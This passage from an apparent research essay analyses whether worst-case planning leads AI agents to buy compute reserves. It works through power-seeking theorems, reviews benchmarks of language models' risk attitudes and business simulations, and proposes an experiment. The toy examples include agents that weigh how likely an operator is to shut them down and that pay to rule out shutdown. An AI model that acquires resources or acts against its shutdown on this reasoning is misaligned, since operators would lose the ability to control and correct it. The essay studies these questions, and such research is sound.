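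A second reserve would cost another 0.1 and add nothing, so distrust gives this agent a reason to hold only enough to cover the worst case, though that can be a lot. Suppose the task may need any number of units of compute up to 40, with no probabilities given, and each unit costs 0.02. The robust agent buys all 40 and spends 0.8 on a task worth 1, even if most such tasks need one or two units. If the range runs up to 60, it buys none, because covering the worst case would cost more than the task is worth. The reserve depends on the top of the range, so the choice of which models belong in the set largely determines how much the agent accumulates. Economists use detection error probabilities to limit that choice, and a designer could do the same by excluding models that the data clearly contradict.

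Distrust also matters less if the reserve lasts. If it lasts for three tasks, the agent that relies on 0.05 expects to lose 0.15 without it, so that agent also gives up the 0.1 to get it. A long-lived agent may therefore build up durable resources without distrusting anything.

### Doubts that stop the purchase

The next table starts from the single task and changes one assumption at a time. The values are those the robust agent plans for.

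| Case | With the reserve | Without it | Buys? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve always works | 0.90 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Reserve may work only 30% of the time | 0.76 | 0.80 | No |
| Operator supplies compute at least 60% of the time | 0.90 | 0.92 | No |
| Buying may bring a shutdown, chance up to 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.80 | No |

A reserve may fail because a cloud provider withdraws rented machines or because the software does not run on them. If the reserve may work as little as 30 percent of the time, the agent plans for a 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 chance that it pays for the reserve and fails anyway. It buys the reserve only if it is sure the reserve will work at least half the time. The household that doubted its bank, in the section on when ambiguity aversion means less saving, behaved the same way.

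An operator who grants compute on request is the agent's insurer. If the operator grants at least 60 percent of requests, the worst-case failure rate without a reserve is only 0.08, which is less than the agent gives up by holding one. If the operator might grant only 40 percent, the agent expects 0.88 without a reserve, so it holds one. The firm in the section on banks and firms that hoard cash made the same choice when it drew on its credit line early. A good average record may not be enough, because an operator who has granted 95 of the last 100 requests might still refuse every request of some new kind. When a task of that kind comes up, a worst-case planner assumes it will get no help.

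A purchase may also alarm the operator, who may switch the agent off. If the chance of this is above 0.1, the agent does not buy. The firm in Nishimura and Ozaki's model similarly delays building its factory because building would expose it to profits it cannot predict.

Distrust makes the agent spend more, not less, if the shutdown may come whether or not it acquires anything and spending would prevent it. Suppose the agent doesn't need extra compute, and the chance of a shutdown is between 0 and 0.15 unless it pays 0.1 for a measure that rules it out. The robust agent expects 0.85 if it does nothing and 0.90 if it pays, so it pays. An agent that relies on an estimate of 0.05 expects 0.95 if it does nothing, so it does not pay. Alary and colleagues' result on removing a risk completely, in the section on making losses smaller or rarer, applies here too.

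Several mild doubts can together make the reserve not worth buying. Suppose the reserve works at least 80 percent of the time, the operator helps at least 20 percent of the time, and the chance of a shutdown after buying is at most 0.03. The reserve is still worth buying under any one of these doubts alone. Under all three, assuming they are independent, the agent expects 0.839 with the reserve and 0.840 without it.

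### The case that any capable agent gains from power

The example takes the agent's goal as given. There is a more general argument that almost any capable agent has reason to acquire resources, whatever its goal and however much it trusts its model.

If an agent gets new options for free and its old ones stay exactly as good, its best attainable result cannot get worse, because it can ignore the new ones. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) state this for expected value in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, with the model held fixed. It also holds for worst-case value, since a plan that was available before still has the same worst case. But they point out that in practice, acquiring resources can take time, change the environment or provoke a response. The price of the reserve and the threat of a shutdown are complications of this kind, and once they are included, the inequality no longer guarantees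 that the agent does at least as well by acquiring the reserve.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, turns the idea into a theory of power. He measures an agent's position by the set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) it can bring about. He imagines an agent whose goals are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will give something up or take some risk to get there. Tarsney thinks that money, energy and compute come close to enlarging the set in this way, though he admits that this view of them involves quite a bit of idealisation. He argues that staying in operation nearly always enlarges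 the set too.

His proofs assume an agent that maximises expected utility, and at least one of his examples fails for a robust agent. He argues that free information never shrinks the set of lotteries, so an agent should always want it. Suppose a robust agent can pay 0.4 for a bet that pays 1 if a fair coin has landed heads. A second coin, of unknown bias, has also landed. Without more information, the chance of heads is 0.5 and the agent bets. If it learns that the coins match, the chance that the fair coin landed heads becomes the second coin's unknown bias, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Learning that they differ leaves it equally unsure. Either way, the worst-case chance of heads is now 0, so the agent refuses a bet it wanted before and would have done better without the information. It can avoid this by committing in advance to ignore the information. The infra-Bayesian method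 that Aryal and colleagues use has an updating rule designed to keep later choices consistent with the original plan.

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that finds only one outcome bad prefers the first position, where it can avoid that outcome with probability 1 rather than 4/5. An agent that finds only one outcome good prefers the second, where it can get that outcome with probability 3/5 rather than 1/2.

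Suppose each agent distrusts the odds of whatever it does not control. The agent with one bad outcome still gets 1 by ruling that outcome out, but only 3/5 in the other position, because the remaining 2/5 may all fall on the bad outcome. The agent with one good outcome still gets 3/5 by raising the chance of that outcome, but may get 0 by ruling out another. Distrust makes each agent value guaranteed control more, but they still want different kinds of control.

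Tarsney expects his results to be most predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would remove nearly all ambiguity, so a robust agent that was sure of getting it would give up at least as much for it as an ordinary one. But trying to get it is usually a gamble with unknown odds. If the chance of success might be close to zero and failure means being shut down, the robust agent does not try.

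### Counting goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and colleagues reach a related conclusion by counting goals. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) illustrate the idea with a small Pac-Man example in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. The player can die at once to a ghost, or escape and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Death gets the 10 in only two of them, so escaping is best in the other four.

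The theorem generalises this to any case where one choice leads to a larger set of futures than another, meaning that the larger set contains a relabelled copy of the smaller. However the rewards are initially assigned to situations, reshuffling them makes the larger set best at least as often as the smaller one. Turner and colleagues define the power of a situation as the average value an agent could achieve from it across many reward functions, adjusted for discounting, and show that larger sets tend to have more power. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adds that the required symmetries arise automatically in many environments where someone can shut down or destroy the agent.

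Turner and Tadepalli show that the agent does not have to be optimal. The tendency also appears in agents that pick at random among good-enough options, and even in agents that minimise utility. It depends on whether changing the goal can redirect the agent from the smaller set to the larger. They list exceptions, such as an agent aligned with human interests or one that does the same thing whatever its goal.

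Their list of decision rules does not include planning against a worst-case model, and under that rule the result can reverse if the agent is uncertain enough. Suppose Pac-Man is unsure whether he can steer once he escapes, so he may end up with either fruit whatever he tries. The worst-case value of escaping is then the utility of the worse fruit. Escaping is better only in the two of the six assignments that give death a utility of 0, and in the other four the robust player chooses the ghost. If he instead thinks each fruit equally likely and trusts that estimate, two assignments favor escaping, two favor the ghost, and two are ties. Having more possible futures is attractive only if the agent trusts its ability to choose among them.

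Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that agents which care about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises three objections to using their results this way.

One objection is that the theorems concern avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, which is not the same as wanting enough resources to disempower people. Most people want money, but few rob banks, because they care about other things too. Thorstad also argues that a designer could replace the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. By the counting argument, most agents would then choose to count sheep. If a sophisticated agent would see that these states are all much the same, counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour.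 His last objection is that an agent follows the goals it has, so the number of reshuffled versions of those goals that would favour power tells us little about an agent trained to have particular ones.

I think the last objection is the most serious, but it does not apply to the reserve example, where the goal is fixed and nothing is counted. The robust agent buys the reserve because the range runs from 0.01 to 0.2 and the price is 0.1. Thorstad's point about degree fully applies to this example, since one reserve covers the worst case and the agent has no use for another.

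Ambiguity aversion therefore changes how much the agent in these general arguments will give up for resources. An agent with any goal will take resources that are free and certain to be useful. It will give up more for them if it distrusts its task demands or its operator, and less if it distrusts the resources themselves or how people will react. Distrust does not give the agent a goal, or a reason to take more from others than its worst case requires.

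### Pessimism as a reason to hold back or hand over

Some researchers value worst-case planning because they expect it to make agents safer. An agent that judges each action by its worst plausible outcome should avoid unfamiliar actions, which have the widest range of plausible outcomes, or leave them to a person who knows more.

Experiments by Aryal and colleagues support the first half of this argument. Their agent uses ordinary probabilities where it has grounds for them and a worst-case rule elsewhere. In one test, it chooses repeatedly between two arms, like those of a slot machine, that give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In a risky world, choosing the 0.7 arm sometimes makes the agent lose 1,000. The agent has no probability for whether its world is risky.

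When 99 percent of worlds were risky, the robust agent had a catastrophe in 4 percent of runs and a median regret of 9.6, where regret is the expected reward lost compared with the best possible choices. An ordinary agent that wrongly put the chance of a risky world at 1 percent had a catastrophe in 65 percent of runs and a median regret of about 610. An ordinary agent that correctly put the chance at 99 percent did exactly as well as the robust one, so the right belief was enough to make an agent cautious without worst-case planning.

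When 99 percent of worlds were safe, the robust agent never suffered a catastrophe, but its median regret was 39.6, against 0.4 for an ordinary agent with the correct belief. That regret is equivalent to about 99 pulls of the worse arm. The robust agent kept avoiding the tempting arm even though that arm was nearly always harmless.

In another test, one arm gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism resets both probabilities each round. The robust agent always pulls the second arm because its minimum is higher. It would do so even if the first arm had given more rewards over many rounds, because the mechanism might be keeping that arm's probability high only until the agent switches to it. This resembles Dow and Werlang's investor, who stays out of an asset over a range of prices.

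Whether pessimism discourages hoarding depends on what the agent is used to. If it has rented compute thousands of times with a narrow range of consequences, a worst-case rule gives it little reason to avoid renting more. Copying itself to someone else's servers would be new, and its set of models would probably include bad outcomes such as a shutdown. Pessimism would therefore discourage unusual ways of acquiring resources much more than ordinary ones. Doing nothing isn't always the safe choice, either. In the reserve example, the agent faces a worst case of 0.80 if it buys nothing, and pessimism makes it act.

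The argument that pessimistic agents will defer to people holds only under a similar condition. Suppose the agent can hand its task to the operator, who will succeed at least 85 percent of the time. An ordinary agent expects 0.95 on its own, so it never hands the task over. The robust agent still prefers a reliable reserve, which gives it 0.90. But if buying the reserve may lead to a shutdown, the robust agent expects 0.75 with the reserve, 0.80 on its own without it and 0.85 if it hands the task over, so it defers. If the operator might succeed only 70 percent of the time, it keeps the task. A robust agent defers when it has less doubt about the person than about its own options. A design that relies on deference would have to ensure this, especially in unfamiliar situations, where the agent may have the least evidence about how well the person will do.

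## What tests of AI systems show about caution and hoarding

A worst-case planner should buy a reserve when it distrusts its tasks more than it distrusts the reserve. There is little evidence on whether existing AI systems behave this way. Researchers have asked language models, programs that learn to write from large amounts of text, to choose between gambles and to run simulated businesses. Others have built small agents that plan for the worst case. None of these researchers both varied how well an agent knew the odds and measured how much it stockpiled.

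### Gambles with known odds

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, offered nine language models a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds. In one version, the gamble paid 20 tokens or nothing, and the sure amount ranged from 5 to 15 tokens. A model that maximises its expected payoff gambles when the sure amount is 9 and takes the sure amount when it is more than 10, so it switches at about 9.5 or 10. A cautious model switches at a lower amount.

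OpenAI's larger models have moved towards this point. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. Many recent models from other companies are also close to risk-neutral when little is at stake. They become more cautious with larger sums. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 would give up about 10 percent of the expected payoff to avoid a gamble worth $10 on average, and 24 percent to avoid one worth $10 million. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were roughly zero and 8 percent. These attitudes can change quickly between versions. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), several older models, including a Claude model, were strongly risk-seeking.

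A risk-neutral model may still hold a reserve, as the robust agent in the reserve example did. Mikaelson and colleagues used only gambles with known odds, so their results cannot show whether a language model would do the same.

The researchers also told some models that their tokens would determine how many extra GPU cores (processors that run AI programs) they received for future tasks. In other versions, the tokens stood for money or for how strongly the model would be steered towards helpful behaviour. These stakes significantly changed a model's choices in 20 of 42 comparisons, and in 18 of those the model became more cautious.

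A model that is cautious about a gamble over GPU cores ends up with fewer cores on average, because it turns down the option with the higher expected payoff. Compute is the payoff in this test, whereas in the reserve example it protected against failure. Caution here is therefore not evidence that a model would hoard compute, and may even be evidence that it wouldn't.

Claude Opus 5 was the most cautious of the leading models, especially when the question concerned its own position. In one scenario it could make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or accept a gamble that would let it make either 80 or 10. It took the 14, although the gamble averaged 45, and wrote that human oversight catches errors it might miss. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol compared the averages and gambled, even when the guaranteed number was 34. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that such explanations may not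 reflect how a model decides. If this one does, Opus 5 was cautious because of a view about oversight that it probably acquired in training, not because it compared several models of the world.

Opus 5's answers also depended on presentation. Its switching point moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts were shown together or one at a time, while the switching points of the other three leading models in that test did not move. The paper's text describes Opus 5 as the more stable model, but its figures show the opposite. The later Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to answer. It refused the question about autonomy 89 percent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 percent of the time when the sure option came first. Worst-case planning might justify doing nothing, but it would not make that choice depend on the order of the options.

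### Ellsberg's urn for a language model

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered language models a choice between betting on an urn with 25 winning and 25 losing balls and betting on an urn with 50 balls in an unknown mix. Their main model, Qwen3-4B, is a small Alibaba model that reasons in writing before it answers. It strongly preferred the urn with the known mix. When it knew the odds of every option, it maximised its expected payoff almost exactly.

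The robust agent in the reserve example has this same combination, so this is the most relevant finding about language models. But it does not show how much the model would give up to avoid unknown odds. If a model has no reason to favour either colour, the two urns offer the same average payoff, so even a model with only a slight dislike of ambiguity could choose the known urn every time. Ellsberg and the Dutch survey also tested people with worse known odds. Without a similar test, nobody can say whether the model would give up 0.1 of a task's value for a reserve or next to nothing.

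The model may also have learned the usual answer from its training text, since Ellsberg's choices appear in many textbooks. Researchers still use his questions, as in *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), and a model that recognises one may repeat what people typically choose. It might not be as cautious about a cloud contract with unknown reliability, which doesn't resemble Ellsberg's urn questions.

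Qwen3's attitude to ambiguity also depended on how sadness was induced. When Tak and colleagues told the model to act sad, it avoided the unknown urn slightly more. When they instead produced sadness by altering the model's internal activity, it avoided the unknown urn less, especially when the prize was large. A φ or θ fitted to one set of answers would therefore probably fail to predict the other set.

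### Agents that plan for the worst case

Aryal and colleagues built an infra-Bayesian agent that took the safer option in their tests. It could not have held a buffer, because only what it had learned carried over from one round to the next. It also could not choose to do nothing, because it had to pull one of two arms in every round.

The agent's caution worked rather like an insurance premium. In the mostly safe worlds, its regret at the 95th percentile was 40.0, barely above the median, so it gave up nearly the same amount whatever happened. An observer could not tell from its choices alone that it was planning for the worst, though. In the test where an unknown mechanism reset the odds each round, an ordinary agent that gave equal weight to all the allowed odds would have pulled the same arm. Aryal and colleagues plan to extend their method to decisions with several steps, where an agent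 could buy something now and use it later.

Planning for the worst case can be wasteful when nobody is working against the agent. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a drone flying in wind. The wind does not respond to the drone's plans, so considering only the worst wind may be too conservative. The paper proposes choosing, among the plans with the best worst case, one for which no other plan does at least as well under every model and better under some. If the reserve in the example cost 0.2, the worst case would be 0.80 with or without it. Not buying would do better under every other model, so a best-effort agent would not buy. It would still buy a reserve that improved the worst case.

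An agent can also behave as if it had a set of models without being given one. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of past decisions and cannot try anything new. Some methods give the lowest possible reward to every action missing from the record, so that the agent does not overrate them. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) shows that this is equivalent to planning against the worst model in a particular set.

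Whether a pessimistic agent hoards would then depend largely on the record. If the record came from managers who kept large stocks, the agent would avoid running stocks down, because that would be unfamiliar. If they had kept little, it would avoid building up a large stock. This is only a prediction, since none of these papers tested such an agent on managing stocks.

### Running a business

Language-model agents have managed money in several simulated businesses. In the early *Vending-Bench* (2025), long runs usually failed because an agent misread its situation, for instance by believing an order had already arrived. A low cash reserve in such a test may therefore result from a mistake rather than a willingness to take risks.

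In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models each ran online shops for a simulated year, five times, starting with 100,000 yuan. Money from sales stayed in escrow for nine days, and the agent then had to withdraw it before it could pay any bills. Ten consecutive days with an overdrawn bank account meant bankruptcy, which ended 10 of the 90 runs. Two runs by GPT-5.5 failed on day 17, before any sales money had arrived. On 66 of the 177 overdrawn days across all runs, the agent had enough money in its sales account to cover the shortfall but had not withdrawn it.

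Three models kept at least 15,000 yuan in the bank throughout every run, and they finished sixth, tenth and eleventh. The two that earned most, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, held the smallest average buffers of the 14 models that never went bankrupt. The paper concludes that a large buffer helps a model survive but limits its growth. That is plausible, but the small buffers may be a result of skill, since a model that finds good uses for its cash will also hold less of it.

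These agents did not know how demand worked, and 152 of the 576 suppliers were fraudulent. But every run used the same simulated market, so the test cannot show whether greater uncertainty would have led the agents to keep more cash.

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on managing the finances of a simulated lending company through a downturn. Each run started with $15 million and lasted up to 132 months. Each month the agent could try to raise money, reconcile the accounts or do nothing. Money could take six months to arrive, and a negative cash balance ended the run. Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when the economy turned bad, and 16 percent of the models' runs lasted to the end. Two experienced finance professionals also took the test, and both survived. The table compares them with four of the models.

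| Manager | Runs that survived | Money raised ($ million) | Highest cash balance ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human professionals | 100% | 207 | 181 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 92 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 62 | 54 |
| GLM-5 | 20% | 73 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 2 | 39 |

Most models did not prepare. GPT-5.4 did nothing in 99 percent of months, and a larger Qwen model made many forecasts but put off raising money until its cash had almost run out. These models date from early 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

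The scoring gave the professionals a reason to hold cash apart from precaution, although their holdings look like precautionary saving. The final score was the cash in hand plus five times the last year's revenue, minus a small charge for using tools. Cash made up $137 million of the professionals' average score of $152 million. They had raised $131 million by selling shares, and this money carried no interest and never had to be repaid. Even a manager who was sure no downturn would come would have had reason to raise as much as possible.

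The same difficulty arises in other business tests. *AutoVend* (2026) has agents run 20 vending machines for 180 days to maximise net assets, so accumulating assets is the task itself. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), six agents ran the farms, roasters and shops of a coffee supply chain for 90 days, each trying to maximise its net income. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, with GPT-6 Astra close behind. High income shows that an agent can acquire resources, but not that it does so because it distrusts its forecasts.

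### Caution by instruction

Researchers can make a language model hold more stock by telling it to. In a supply-chain game, *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (2025) prompts a "highly risk-averse" agent to keep higher inventories and avoid running out at all costs. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) instead prompts a risk-averse manager to order less, to avoid being left with unsold goods. The same label leads to opposite behaviour because the two prompts specify different losses to avoid.

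An agent that really distrusts a forecast may also hold less stock. Suppose a shop can order 100 or 200 units at 4 each, sells them at 10, and cannot return what is left. Demand will be 100 or 200. If both are equally likely, ordering 200 earns 700 on average, while ordering 100 earns 600 whatever the demand. If the chance of high demand might be as low as 0.3, ordering 200 earns only 500 on average in the worst case, so an agent that plans for the worst case across a set of models would order 100. An agent that stocks up because it was instructed to would still order 200.

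*AIM-Bench* (2025) compares language models' ordering decisions in a task where only demand is random and one where delivery times are random too. But goods carry over to the next period only in the second task, which is a reason to hold more stock regardless of uncertainty.

Language models also give people savings advice. The advice in *AI Financial Advice* (2026) implies unusually high patience, and 31 percent of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10 percent. In the permanent-income model, high patience and distrust can lead to the same saving, so the apparent patience may partly reflect caution. The advice after a job loss fits neither explanation well. When income fell by about half, the language model advised people to cut their spending by a similar percentage. In the study's standard comparison model, they would have drawn on their savings and hardly cut back at all. A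 round-number rule for saving seems a more likely source of this advice than worry about bad years, because people who followed it would build up a buffer and then barely use it.

### The missing experiment

To test whether distrust makes an AI system acquire resources, researchers would have to vary the ambiguity while holding the average odds fixed, and let the agent buy a reserve. The reserve example is easy to adapt for this.

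An agent has a task worth 1 if it succeeds, and it can buy a reserve of extra compute. A surge in demand comes with a known chance of 0.2. The agent also names a colour, and the experimenter then draws a ball from a bag of 100 red and black balls. In the first version, the task fails without the reserve only if the surge comes and the ball has the named colour. The chance of this is 0.1 if the bag holds 50 balls of each colour, and anywhere from 0 to 0.2 if the mix is unknown. The experimenter raises the price of the reserve until the agent stops buying it.

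In the second version, the task needs the extra compute whenever the surge comes, but the reserve works only if the ball has the named colour. A reserve is again worth 0.1 on average. The table gives the highest price that each of two risk-neutral agents would pay for the reserve.

| Bag and what it decides | Agent that averages | Worst-case planner |
|---|---|---|
| Known mix, either version | 0.10 | 0.10 |
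| Unknown mix decides whether the task needs the reserve | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Unknown mix decides whether the reserve works | 0.10 | 0 |

In all three rows, an agent that learned in training to always carry spares might pay more than 0.10, and one that follows a general rule against acquiring things might pay less. Only distrust of the odds should raise the price an agent will pay in the second row and lower it in the third. Smooth or multiplier preferences would produce smaller changes in the same directions.

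The agent must not choose its colour by tossing a coin, because the chance of a match would then be one half whatever the bag contains. Each task needs a new bag, filled independently of the last, so that the agent can't learn the mix. Learning alone can raise saving. In *Optimal Savings under Transition Uncertainty and Learning Dynamics* (2026), households that are unsure how their income evolves build larger buffers even though they update ordinary probabilities. Unused reserves must be worth nothing at the end, unlike cash in the business tests.

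If the researchers ran a longer test, in which reserves carry over from one period to the next and the agent can run out of money, they would also need to know how much the agent should hold for risk alone. *Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior* (2025) offers a template by comparing a learning agent with one that knows the odds and solves its saving problem exactly. The second agent saves only to cushion income shocks and stay clear of its borrowing limit.

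The researchers should pose the problem both as a question and inside a working task where the agent pays for the reserve out of its own budget. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that answers about lotteries may not predict what agents do, and comparing the prices from the two versions would measure the difference. The bag should also be replaced with something unfamiliar, such as a queue with an unknown mix of easy and hard jobs, so that a language model does not recognise Ellsberg's urn.

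The table already gives the answer for a program that solves the worst-case equation exactly. The experiment would help us learn about language models and about agents whose training only approximates that equation. It should also offer a second and a third reserve that the task could never use. An agent that paid for those would have some reason to accumulate other than distrust of its forecasts.
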